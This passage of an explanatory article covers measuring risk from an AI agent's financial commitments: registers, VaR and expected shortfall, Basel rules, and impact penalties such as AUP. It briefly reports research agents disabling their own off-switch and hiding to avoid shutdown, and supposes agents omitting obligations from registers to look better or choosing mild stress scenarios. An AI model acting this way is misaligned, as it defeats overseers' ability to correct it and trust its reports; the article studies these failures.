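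A firm should list remote items in its private register, even though accountants deliberately leave them out of published accounts. Published accounts have outside readers, who could miss the important notes among hundreds of trivial ones, and some disclosures would help an opponent in a dispute. Both problems are smaller in a private register. The agent can write an entry with almost no effort, and the principal can sort the list by maximum exposure and read only the top.

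### Is the register complete?

The agent may be the only source of the entries, which is an obvious weakness. It could leave out an obligation because it didn't recognize an indemnity on page 14 of a vendor's terms, because its task ended before it updated the list, or because a shorter list makes its results look better. A neat register that is missing a guarantee may be worse than no register if it stops people from looking for what was left out.

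So the principal needs to check the register against records that the agent didn't write. Confirming the register's entries with the counterparties shows that those entries are real, but it doesn't reveal missing ones. To find those, the principal has to start from the outside records and look for each item in the register. If the bank statements show 40 recurring payments and only 36 of them are in the register, the agent has missed a tenth of the commitments that already cost money.

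Different deals show up in different records. In the example, the bank statement would show the $500 payment but not the 24-month minimum, which the vendor could confirm. The broker's statement would show the trading position and its collateral. For rented servers, the cloud provider's list of what is running is a better check than the bill, because the bill can arrive late.

The guarantee is the hardest to find. Its only trace in the bank records is the $2,000 fee, and few people would investigate an incoming payment as a possible debt. If the agent had given the guarantee for nothing, perhaps to get a better price from the supplier, there would be no payment until the lender demanded $60,000. Asking counterparties works only for the ones the principal knows about. A better method is to have the signing tool, rather than the agent, file a copy of every document in the register at signing.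 This records everything signed through the tool, but misses any promise the agent makes in an ordinary email or by ticking a box on a website.

Some agents may not be connected to any register. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes unapproved use of agents as common inside most organizations, often without the directors' knowledge, though this is its authors' understanding and not a measured figure. If an employee's own agent signs a contract for the firm from a personal laptop, the finance department may have no record of it until the invoice arrives.

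## Third answer: measure the worst outcomes

The agent's three deals cost the firm $10,200 on average, and their maximum exposures add up to $119,500. Neither number helps much in deciding how much cash to keep in reserve, because the average is too low for a firm that can be ruined, and the firm would lose the maximum only if everything failed at once. Risk managers therefore report the average alongside how much the firm loses in the worst few percent of outcomes.

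### Two measures of a bad outcome

Let L be the loss over some chosen period, with a gain counted as a negative loss, and let α be the confidence level, often 95% or 99%. Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest amount that the loss will stay at or below with probability α or more:

VaR_α(L) = min { x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ α }

If a firm's value at risk is $10,000 at 95%, it has at most a 5% chance of losing more than $10,000. The figure doesn't depend on how much more it could lose.

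Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of outcomes. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that sets international standards, describes it as the average of all potential losses beyond the value at risk. This works when losses vary smoothly, but the guarantee in the example costs either nothing or $60,000. Its value at risk at 95% is zero, because the firm has a 98% chance of paying nothing. The only loss beyond that is $60,000, so the Basel description gives the average over the worst 2% of outcomes rather than the worst 5%. A tutorial notebook, *stochastic risk measures*, instead averages the losses at or above the value at risk. For the guarantee, this includes every outcome and gives $1,200.

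Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the measure to losses that jump in this way. They call the measure conditional value at risk, and thought the extension important because many practical models use a limited list of scenarios. For the guarantee, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 2% in which the firm pays $60,000 and another 3% in which it pays nothing, so the average is $24,000.

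The same answer comes from what Rockafellar and Uryasev call a "remarkable minimization formula":

ES_α(L) = min over x of { x + E[max(L − x, 0)] / (1 − α) }

x can be read as a reserve, in dollars, that the firm sets aside. The total is then the reserve plus the expected loss beyond it multiplied by 1/(1 − α), which is 20 at 95%. Expected shortfall is the lowest total that any choice of x gives, and setting x to the value at risk gives that total. With no reserve for the guarantee, the expected loss is $1,200, so the total is $24,000. A reserve of $10,000 lowers the expected loss beyond the reserve to $1,000 but raises the total to $30,000.

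The formula made expected shortfall practical for choosing between portfolios, because a computer can minimize it without first working out the value at risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev also point out in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* that a portfolio with a low expected shortfall must have a low value at risk, though the reverse doesn't hold. The two measures lead to the same choices if losses follow a normal distribution, but the choices can differ for lopsided deals like a guarantee.

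### The example at 95%

The next table applies both measures to the two risky deals. It leaves out the $2,000 fee and the subscription, since they are the same in every outcome.

| Deals | Value at risk, 95% | Expected shortfall, 95% | Chance of insolvency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee alone | $0 | $24,000 | 0% |
| Position alone | −$2,000 (a gain) | $38,000 | 0% |
| Both, independent | $48,000 | $52,800 | 0.08% |
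| Both, guarantee never fails alone | −$2,000 (a gain) | $62,000 | 2% |

In the last two rows, the chance of insolvency rises from 0.08% to 2% when a common cause links the two bad events, yet the value at risk improves from a loss of $48,000 to a gain of $2,000. A principal who saw only the value at risk would therefore pick the more dangerous firm. The value at risk improves because it leaves out the worst 5% of outcomes. If the events are independent, at least one of them happens 5.92% of the time, so some bad outcomes fall outside that 5% and are counted. If the guarantee fails only when the position does, something goes wrong just 4% of the time, and the value at risk leaves out every bad outcome.

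Expected shortfall moves in the right direction, because the outcome that costs $108,000 now makes up two-fifths of the worst 5%. But $62,000 is still well below the firm's $101,500, so a reader might conclude that the firm would survive. The figure averages ruin with milder outcomes. It would be $96,000 at 97.5% and the full $108,000 at 99%. The report should therefore list the chance of insolvency separately.

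### Adding up many separate deals

An agent may make hundreds of deals, and the easiest control is to check each one against a limit as it comes up. Whether that protects the principal depends on how the risk measured for each deal relates to the risk of all the deals combined.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions and called a measure coherent if it meets them all. For a measure ρ and two losses L and M, they are:

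- Monotonicity: if L is no larger than M in every outcome, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M).
- Translation invariance: a sure cost of c adds exactly c, so ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c. The $11,500 of remaining subscription payments would raise every dollar figure for the two deals together by $11,500.
- Positive homogeneity: k times the position has k times the risk, so ρ(kL) = kρ(L) for any positive k.
- Subadditivity: combining two losses never creates extra risk, so ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M).

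Expected shortfall is coherent. Value at risk meets every condition for coherence except subadditivity, which Embrechts and Wang regard as the key difference between the two measures. The table includes a case where value at risk fails this condition. The deals' separate values at risk add up to a gain of $2,000, but when the deals are independent, their combined value at risk is $48,000.

A limit on each deal can therefore fail completely. Suppose the firm forbids any deal with a value at risk above zero at 95%. A guarantee with a 2% chance of default passes whether it is for $60,000 or $6 million. With two independent $60,000 guarantees, the chance that the firm has to pay on at least one is 3.96%, so their combined value at risk is still zero. With three, the chance is 5.88% and the value at risk is $60,000. If one event would trigger all three guarantees, the value at risk is zero again,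 although the firm has a 2% chance of owing $180,000.

Instead of concentrating its $100,000 position in one asset, the agent could split it among ten unrelated assets, each with a 4% chance of losing $4,800 and otherwise gaining $200. The expected gain would still be zero.

| Position | Value at risk, 95% | Expected shortfall, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One asset | −$2,000 (a gain) | $38,000 |
| Ten unrelated assets | $8,000 | About $8,700 |

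Spreading the money across ten positions cuts the expected shortfall by more than three-quarters. But it also turns the value at risk from a gain into a loss, because there is about a 5.8% chance that at least two of the positions will fail. An agent told to keep value at risk low would therefore put everything into one asset.

Subadditivity helps a principal that doesn't know how its deals are connected. The separate expected shortfalls of the guarantee and the position add up to $62,000, and the combined figure can't be higher than that, however the two deals are linked. So the firm can calculate expected shortfall for each deal and add the results. If each figure is right, the total won't be too low, though it may be much too high when there are many deals.

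Homogeneity is harder to defend. Doubling a holding in a thinly traded asset could well more than double the loss in a forced sale, since the holder has to find twice as many buyers. Expected shortfall calculated from past prices leaves this out, as does fair value. The utility-based prices of the first answer, however, rise more than proportionally with the size of a risk.

### Why bank regulators moved to expected shortfall

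From 1996, the Basel rules let banks use a 10-day value at risk to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before the bank's lenders lose anything. In the 2008 financial crisis, this capital was too small to cover banks' trading losses.

The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) lists several reasons. Value at risk didn't capture tail risk, and it gave banks an incentive to take more of it. With a 99% measure, a trader could sell protection against an event with a 0.9% chance without adding to the bank's required capital. The calculations also relied on fairly recent prices, so banks had too little capital after calm years and faced sharply higher requirements once the crisis began.

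In January 2016 the Basel Committee (2016) replaced value at risk with expected shortfall for banks that use their own models of market risk. It set the level at 97.5%, which captures roughly as much risk as value at risk at 99%. For a normal distribution, the two are 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. In the linked example, value at risk at 99% is $108,000, so it would also have shown the danger. Raising the confidence level helps, but value at risk still leaves out any loss rarer than the new cutoff.

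The Basel Committee's current *Internal models approach* also requires banks to calculate expected shortfall for a period of stress. A bank must search back to at least 2007 for the 12 months in which its present portfolio would have lost the most, and scale its estimate to that period. This rule is sensible for an agent's positions too, because the agent may have traded only in a calm market.

Banks still use value at risk in one part of these rules, to measure the risk that a borrower or the issuer of a security defaults. They measure it over one year at the 99.9% level. In the example with independent events, value at risk at that level would be $58,000. Even that level would leave out the outcome that ruins the firm, because that outcome has a 0.08% chance and the level excludes the worst 0.1%.

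The Basel standards take effect only when national regulators adopt them, and adoption has been slow. *Internal model approach* (2023), from the UK regulator, the PRA, describes a capital requirement with an expected-shortfall part and separate parts for default, risks with too little data and risks missing from the model. US agencies made their second full attempt at the wider Basel package on 19 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, its market-risk rules would cover the largest banks and others with significant trading, such as $5 billion in trading assets and liabilities. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) noted that the proposal had no deadline. *US regulators cut FRTB's IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that Isda, a trade body, estimated that the US regulators had cut the capital impact of the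 internal-models rules by 59% and wanted further changes to the default charge.

None of this binds an ordinary firm with an AI agent. But a principal may have the same trouble with an agent's forecasts that banks have had with their models. In a 2013 review, the Basel Committee found the old rules too reliant on models "that reflect a private view of risk". A bank must now get approval for each trading desk separately. The standards, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), include tests that compare the model's results with the desk's actual profits and losses. A desk that fails has to use a standard formula. A principal could likewise rely on a cruder rule until an agent's own risk estimates have proved accurate.

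### Too few bad outcomes to measure

A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 5% is 12 or 13 days and the worst 2.5% is about six. An average of six losses is not very reliable, and an agent that has run for three months would have only one or two to average. A good trading record may contain no sign of the tail.

Testing on historical data helps only if the data include the failures. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested trading agents on real or simulated markets. Only 48 reported controls for survivorship bias, the error of testing on assets that still exist and leaving out those that collapsed. This error removes the largest losses from a study's evidence.

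One-off promises are harder to measure, since a firm that has given one guarantee has no loss data of its own. If the true chance of default is 4% instead of 2%, the guarantee's expected shortfall doubles to $48,000. The Basel Committee concedes that banks can't robustly backtest a default model at a 99.9% confidence level over one year. It tells them to rely more on stress tests and similar methods, and not to limit these to events that have already happened.

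A stress test calculates the loss from a given event without estimating how likely the event is. The register's worst case, which leaves the firm $18,000 short, already amounts to a stress test. The firm still has to judge whether that scenario is plausible enough to act on.

The two methods are more alike than they look. Artzner and colleagues showed in 1999 that scenario-based methods can produce any coherent measure. Expected shortfall at 95% is the largest expected loss someone could get by changing the probabilities of the outcomes without making any outcome more than 20 times as likely. In the linked case, this means raising the chances of losing $108,000 and of losing $48,000 from 2% to 40% each, which again gives $62,000. Stress tests are most useful for outcomes that the model leaves out, because those have a probability of zero, and multiplying it by 20 doesn't change it.

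A stress test covers only the scenarios somebody thinks of. An agent that both makes the deals and picks the scenarios could choose mild ones, even without intending to deceive. The Basel rules have a good answer for risks with too little price data. The bank proposes a stress scenario, and if its supervisor doesn't accept it, the bank has to use the maximum possible loss. Rules for bank lending are stricter still with guarantees. Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III* explains that direct credit substitutes, which include guarantees of debts, count at 100% of their amount.

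Applied to an agent's promises, the rule would require the firm to count its maximum exposure unless someone produces a credible estimate. The guarantee would then count as $60,000. An indemnity with no cap has no maximum to count, which is a good reason to make the agent ask before signing one.

### Losses that arrive together

Even if the example's probabilities of 2% and 4% are exactly right, the combined expected shortfall at 95% can range from $52,000, if the two bad events never coincide, to $62,000. Although that range is fairly narrow, the chance of insolvency within it runs from zero to 2%.

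Past prices are a poor guide to how losses coincide. The 2013 Basel review reports that estimated correlations are extremely unstable, especially in times of stress, so the benefit of spreading risk can disappear when a bank needs it. The Basel rules therefore count only half the benefit that a bank's model estimates. The bank calculates one expected shortfall for all its risks together, using its own correlations, and another by adding up separate figures for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads, then averages the two. If the firm in the example assumed its two deals were independent but applied the same rule, its expected shortfall would be $57,400, halfway between $52,800 and $62,000.

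A reverse stress test doesn't use correlations. It starts from the principal's ruin and works backward to the events that could cause it. After it makes the remaining subscription payments, the firm has $90,000 to lose.

- The guarantee can't ruin the firm alone, since it costs at most $60,000.
- The position can do so only if the asset loses more than 90% of its value.
- Together they do so if the supplier defaults and the asset falls by more than 30%.

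The 30% figure is useful because it shows that a much smaller fall than the 48% assumed in the example's bad outcome is enough if the lender calls on the guarantee. The principal can then ask what might cause both the fall and the call. If the supplier makes the asset, the answer is obvious to anyone who sees the two contracts side by side, but the agent may not have seen them together if it signed them in separate tasks.

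This takes a few minutes with three deals, but 300 deals have far too many combinations to check by hand. The principal would have to start with the largest exposures and group them by counterparty or supplier. The method also depends on a complete register.

### How long the firm is exposed

Value at risk and expected shortfall are both calculated over a set period, and a short period can make the risk of a long promise look very small. Suppose the guarantee runs for two years and its 2% chance of default is spread evenly over them. In any one month the chance is about 0.08%, and the expected shortfall at 95% falls from $24,000 to about $1,000. The firm's monthly risk report would show only that smaller amount in each of the 24 months, although the guarantee is the same.

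A short period makes sense only if the firm can sell or hedge its position by the end of it. The old Basel rules assumed that banks could do this within 10 days for any trading position. In the crisis it took much longer, and the Basel Committee called the assumption false in its review. The Committee replaced the single period with liquidity horizons, which are estimates of how long a bank would need to remove a risk in a stressed market without moving prices. They now range from 10 days for the share prices of large companies to 120 for the most illiquid risks, with 20 for the share prices of small companies and 60 for riskier corporate debt. For a position with a single risk, going from 10 days to 120 multiplies the measured loss by about 3.5, the square root of 12.

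The firm can't sell its guarantee, so the right period for it is the remaining life of the debt. For the trading position, the right period is the time the agent would need to close it on a bad day. Xia and colleagues list stop-loss limits among the usual risk controls in trading agents. A stop-loss is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. It works well if the price falls gradually, but if the asset opens 48% lower one morning, the agent sells at that lower price.

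### Running out of cash first

Everything so far compares the firm's money with its losses at the end of a period. A firm can also fail during that period if it must pay cash before a loss has had time to reverse.

Suppose the firm has $81,500 in cash and $20,000 at the broker. The lender calls on the guarantee, and the firm pays $60,000. That night the asset falls by 45%, so the position has lost $25,000 more than the stake, and the broker demands at least that much by the next day. The firm has only $21,500, so the broker closes the position and the firm is left owing $3,500. A month later the asset has recovered and is 2% above its original price. Calculated from the end-of-month price alone, the firm's loss would have been $58,000, which it could afford.

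*Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) argues that risk over several periods differs in many ways from risk over one, partly because of what happens and what people learn in between, and proposes coherence conditions for that setting. A small firm could hardly be expected to apply them, but it can list the cash it might need by each date. The list below uses the example's bad outcome and assumes that the broker allows one day and the lender ten.

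| Date | Payment | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | $81,500 |
| Day 1 | $28,000 to the broker, after a 48% fall | $53,500 |
| Day 10 | $60,000 to the supplier's lender | −$6,500 |
| Months 2 to 24 | $11,500 for the subscription | −$18,000 |

The final total is the same as in the register, but the firm can now see from the dates that it has ten days to find $6,500. It would do better to arrange a credit line beforehand than to look for a lender after a default and a crash. Any debt the agent has agreed to repay on demand, such as a loan the lender can recall at any time, belongs on day 1 of the list at its full amount. This applies even if the assets the agent bought with the money are worth more than the debt, because the firm may not be able to sell them by the next morning.

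## Fourth answer: measure what the principal can still do

The day after the agent makes its three deals, the firm has $81,500 in the bank and can pay every bill. But if a supplier offered a batch of stock in a clearance sale that day for $85,000 in cash, the firm couldn't buy it, because $20,000 of its money is with the broker. The firm hasn't lost any money and may never lose any, but it can no longer make a purchase it could have made before the deals.

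Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, turned this kind of loss into a measure while looking for a way to prevent side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to carry a box across a room without breaking a vase. The designer can add a rule about the vase, but not about everything else in the room. Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do other tasks in the same place, such as putting flowers in the vase, which is impossible if the vase is broken. So the designer can describe possible future tasks instead of every kind of damage.

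A principal has much the same problem. A firm might tell an agent to find a service for three months without mentioning that it may want to hire someone in the spring. Attainable value is how well the firm could still achieve a given goal from its current position. It can account for the possible hire even if nobody told the agent about it.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that the designer will sometimes get the agent's goal wrong and correct it later. A correction is no use if the agent has already broken the equipment that the right goal requires. Nobody knows the right goal in advance, but an action that interferes with many goals probably interferes with that one too. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), works as follows:

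1. The designer gives the agent a main task, with a reward R, and a set of auxiliary goals. The right goal doesn't have to be among them.
2. For each auxiliary goal i, the agent learns a value function Qᵢ(s, a). This is the total reward it could expect for goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued only goal i, as well as possible. Later rewards count for slightly less.
3. The agent compares this value with the value of doing nothing for one step.
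4. It adds up the differences, treating gains and losses alike, and subtracts a multiple of the total from its reward.

In symbols:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Dividing by the scale makes the penalty independent of the units the designer chose for the auxiliary goals. The weight λ sets how cautious the agent is. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as the designer's belief about how wrong R might be.

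### Three goals for the firm

The following application to the firm is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the firm might want to do one of three things: hire someone for $50,000 over the next two years, buy $85,000 of stock tomorrow, or repay a $95,000 loan in two years, if it borrowed that much for a machine. The value of each goal is the chance that the firm could pay for it with its own money. The last column assumes that the guarantee never fails alone.

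| Goal | Doing nothing | Subscription only | Guarantee only | Position only | All three deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Buy stock tomorrow | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Repay the loan | 100% | 0% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| Penalty | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2.04 |
| Penalty / scale | 0 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

The subscription leaves the firm with $88,000 after two years, which is enough for the hire but not for the loan. The trading position blocks the stock purchase even if it never loses money. The position alone can't prevent the hire, since the firm keeps $52,000 even in the bad outcome. If the firm also has the subscription, it would keep only $40,000 in that outcome, which is too little for the hire.

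The result depends heavily on the choice of goals. If the loan were for $85,000, the subscription would incur no penalty. A long list of goals makes the measure less arbitrary. With 100 goals costing $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $100,000, the subscription would put 12 of them out of reach.

### Crediting only what was possible anyway

Krakovna and colleagues add a reward for future tasks instead of subtracting a penalty. Each future task is to reach some goal state and is worth γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed and γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a goal 10 steps away is worth 0.90 and one 50 steps away is worth 0.61. The reward therefore falls when a goal is delayed as well as when it is lost, so the measure covers a firm that could still hire someone, but only a year later than planned.

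A reward of this kind can make the agent interfere with other people. If a person is about to eat some food, the agent gains by taking it away, because eating it would make any later task involving the food impossible. A firm's agent might likewise block a colleague's purchase to keep cash available. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by simulating a second agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. The first agent gets credit for a task only once both agents could have completed it. In a world without chance events, the value of each task is the smaller of the two agents' values, so the agent can't gain by preserving something that would have disappeared anyway.

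### Tests on small grids

The original tests are now mainly of historical interest because they used simple learning programs on small grids, not LLM agents with bank accounts. Turner and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1 for its task and recorded a penalty of 2, hidden from the agent, if it caused a side effect. An ordinary learner pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, bumped into a person, and disabled its own off-switch. The full version of AUP avoided all three. It also passed two tests for perverse behavior. It didn't put a vase back on a conveyor belt after earning a reward for rescuing it, and it didn't stop a pallet that was already moving toward a person.

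The auxiliary goals in these tests were random. The default was 30, but five were enough in the test with the crate, which supports the idea that actions that harm one goal tend to harm many. When λ was above 1, however, the agent never finished a task that ended the episode, because ending it put every auxiliary goal out of reach. Turner and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time:

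| Version of AUP | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Full version, comparing outcomes nine steps ahead | None |
| Looks only one step ahead | Off-switch |
| Compares with the starting situation | Off-switch, pallet |
| Compares with never having acted | Conveyor belt |
| Penalizes only losses of ability | Off-switch |

Krakovna and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, which rewards an agent for being able to return to its starting state. The rule failed whenever the task required an irreversible step, because the agent lost the reward whatever it did and had no reason to avoid further damage. This is a serious weakness for an agent that spends money, since few payments are reversible. Agents using the exact future-task method caused no side effects on the grids where it could run, but the method ran out of memory on the largest grid. On that grid, an agent using an approximation caused 1.04 side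 effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

Newer benchmarks count the unrequested changes that current agents make. This is more direct, but the count doesn't show which changes matter to the principal's later goals.

### Choosing the weight

A common way to set λ is to start high and lower it until the agent does useful work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that the useful range can be narrow, so a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

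Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent works. A main agent scores several possible actions, and a group of overseers scores them too. An overseer can be anything that produces a number, such as a smaller language model, so nobody has to learn a full value function for every goal. The penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for the action and its score for a cautious default. After each action, the controller observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

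New λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the average loss the principal will tolerate, and η scales each adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 safe actions to undo the effect of one full loss. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss after t + 1 decisions is at most α plus a constant divided by t + 1, even if an adversary picks the situations. The proof requires that the cautious default never causes a loss.

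They tested the method on text games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that adds labels for unethical choices. Five overseers running on a smaller model constrained an agent running on a larger one, for 100 steps in each of ten runs. These are the results for one game:

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most cautious choice | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
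| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

In a second test, weaker models reviewed a stronger model's software repairs, some of which contained deliberate flaws. The system accepted flawed work on 5.0% of tasks when the target was 5%, and on 9.7% when the target was 10%. But at the 5% target, the chosen repairs solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% without oversight and 12.0% for the cautious default.

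This method looks useful for frequent, small mistakes such as unwanted subscriptions, but much less useful for guarantees. If the controller receives loss data late, the bound grows by the longest delay, counted in decisions, divided by t + 1. An agent that makes ten decisions a day and gives guarantees that may fail two years later has a delay of 7,300 decisions. For the first two years, the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run rate.

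### A free trial that renews in 30 days

Suppose the agent signs up for a free trial that becomes a 12-month contract at $500 a month unless someone cancels within 30 days. The contract would cost $6,000 and leave the firm with $94,000, too little to repay the $95,000 loan. But AUP's one-step comparison gives the sign-up almost no penalty, because the value function is calculated for a firm that pursues the loan goal as well as possible from the next step on. Such a firm would cancel the trial at once.

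Turner and colleagues found the same flaw in the off-switch test. In their example, the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it at the first step appears to gain the agent very little, because it could still do so at the second. With their usual discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, but it would be 250 if it were measured against the agent actually being off.

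Their remedy is a rollout, a simulation of what happens over several steps. They compare two simulated futures, one in which the agent signs up for the trial and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. Comparing the attainable values at the end reveals the contract, provided the simulation runs past day 30. If each step were a day, the nine-step rollouts in the original tests would end three weeks too early.

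Rollouts can also be too pessimistic. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent in such a simulation can jump but can't prepare to land, because it does nothing after its first action. An agent that will reliably cancel on day 29 gets the same penalty as one that will forget. A firm would do better to simulate cancellation with a realistic probability, which Einav and colleagues' card data suggest could be quite low.

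Even a long enough rollout may not make the agent cancel the trial. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that opens a door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. AUP predicts the breakage and penalizes the agent for opening the door, but at the next step it treats the open door as the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. Likewise, AUP penalizes the agent once for starting the trial, and from then on treats the renewal as part of the default.

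### Ruin inside an average

In the firm's table, the guarantee's penalty is only 4% of the subscription's, although the guarantee could cost $60,000. A value function is an average, so a 2% chance of losing a goal lowers that goal's value by only two percentage points. With the list of 100 goals, the guarantee would lower the average number within reach by 1.16, which is close to its expected cost of $1,200 as a share of the firm's money. When goals are evenly spread, attainable value therefore measures almost the same thing as expected value.

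The average can even rise when insolvency becomes more likely. The firm can still afford the hire with probability 94.08% if the two bad events are independent, and 96% if the guarantee never fails alone. The firm scores better in the second case, but it is 25 times as likely to become insolvent. This happens because being $8,000 short of the cost of a hire counts the same as being ruined. Adding survival as a goal would help, since the firm survives with probability 99.92% in the first case and 98% in the second.

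*Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization* (2023) accounts for rare hazards by replacing the expected cost of an agent's actions with expected shortfall, the average cost in the worst outcomes. The firm could do the same for each goal by measuring its chance of reaching that goal in the worst outcomes. The guarantee lowers the chance of affording the hire to 98% over all outcomes, but to 60% in the worst 5%.

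### Whose ability counts

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-task method both protect the agent's own options. But an agent can commit the firm to paying $60,000 without losing any of its own abilities, as long as its tools and passwords still work. Shutting the agent down would remove all of its abilities and might cost the firm almost nothing.

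*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead rewards the agent according to how well others can do. In one test, two agents each needed the same key to finish a job. When the first agent ignored the second, it left with the key, scoring −24 while the second scored −123. When it gave the second agent's reward a weight of just over 1%, it returned the key, which lowered its own score by one point to −25 and raised the second agent's by 90 points to −33.

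This is much closer to what a principal needs, but someone has to supply the other party's value functions, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to obtain realistic ones. They also propose scoring the agent on whichever value function gives the worst result, to avoid rare disasters. But each function is still an average, so it could hide a 2% chance of ruin.

Some later work measures what people are able to do without knowing what they want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also uses possible goals, because people's actual goals change and are hard to identify. This ability is easier to measure for a firm than for people in general, because many of a firm's goals depend mainly on how much cash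 it has and when. A register of commitments supplies much of that information.

### When a gain counts as harm

If the agent wins a $20,000 refund, the firm could buy a $110,000 van that it couldn't afford before. If buying the van is one of the auxiliary goals, AUP penalizes the refund, because it penalizes increases as well as decreases in the ability to achieve those goals.

Turner and colleagues had a good reason to penalize gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects someone to switch it off can gain ability by hiding, and a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage that. The version that penalizes only losses failed the off-switch test for this reason.

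The reason applies to the agent's ability, not the firm's. A sensible compromise would count only losses in what the firm can do, but both gains and losses in what the agent can do. The agent would then not be penalized for the refund, but it would be penalized for raising its own card limit from $5,000 to $50,000, even before it spent anything.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues include a version that counts only losses. It gives each goal the smaller of its starting and final values, so improvements add nothing. They note that an agent could still do harm and then just enough good to balance it. For example, a $10,000 refund could offset a useless $10,000 contract.

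### If the firm would have signed anyway

The penalty for the subscription also depends on the baseline. The subscription costs the firm $12,000 more over two years than doing nothing. If the firm would otherwise have bought the service for three months at the same monthly price, the difference is $10,500. If an employee was about to sign the same 24-month contract, the difference is zero.

Krakovna and colleagues mean the baseline to represent what happens by default, whether or not that is good, so that the agent isn't blamed for outcomes it didn't cause. They leave open how to choose it. Comparing with the firm's starting position is simple, but it would blame the agent for a rent increase by the landlord. Comparing with a future in which the agent never acted avoids this, but it can reward the agent for undoing its own work, as in the conveyor-belt test. A firm's agent might find a cheaper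 supplier, collect its reward and then cancel the contract to return the firm to the baseline.

AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. But then the agent has no reason to close the door or cancel the trial. Lindner and colleagues conclude that existing baselines either allow both good and bad kinds of undoing or prevent both, and they consider the problem unsolved.

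Doing nothing can also be unsafe, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of an agent driving a car on a highway. Similarly, if an agent that manages a firm's contracts does nothing, insurance lapses and unwanted subscriptions renew. If the agent's impact is measured against doing nothing, letting a subscription renew incurs no penalty, while cancelling it to free up money can incur one.

Judging what the agent caused requires a baseline, but the firm's exposure doesn't depend on one. Even if an employee would have signed up for the same subscription, the firm still has 23 payments to make, and its register should show $11,500.

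## Fifth answer: limit or transfer the exposure in advance

Once the agent has signed the guarantee, the firm can price, record and stress-test it, but will still owe $60,000 if the supplier defaults. The firm may misjudge the chance of default, but it knows the most it could owe, which is a good reason to limit or transfer that amount before the agent acts. It can cap what the agent may take on, require someone else to post collateral against a failure, or buy insurance.

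Other industries already limit or transfer exposure in advance, as when builders post performance bonds or brokers require margin from traders. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that users of AI agents need similar protection, because no training method can remove every failure and users who can't limit their losses will give agents only low-stakes tasks. They propose the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), rules for when money moves between a user and an agent's provider and who pays if the task goes wrong.

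### Escrow, collateral and underwriting

For a task such as writing a report, the user risks only the fee. Under ARS, the user pays it into escrow, an account that a third party controls, and the provider receives it only if the work passes an agreed check. Escrow isn't enough for a trade or a currency exchange, because the agent needs the user's own money before anyone can check the result. For these tasks ARS adds an underwriter, which takes on the risk of loss in return for a premium. The steps are:

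1. The user and the provider sign an agreement that sets out the task, the fee, the test of success and the deadlines. The user puts the fee in escrow.
2. The provider asks the underwriter to cover the user's money. The underwriter either refuses or quotes a premium and says how much collateral the provider must post.
3. If the user pays the premium and the provider posts the collateral, the cover takes effect. Otherwise the task can go ahead only if the user signs a statement accepting the whole risk.
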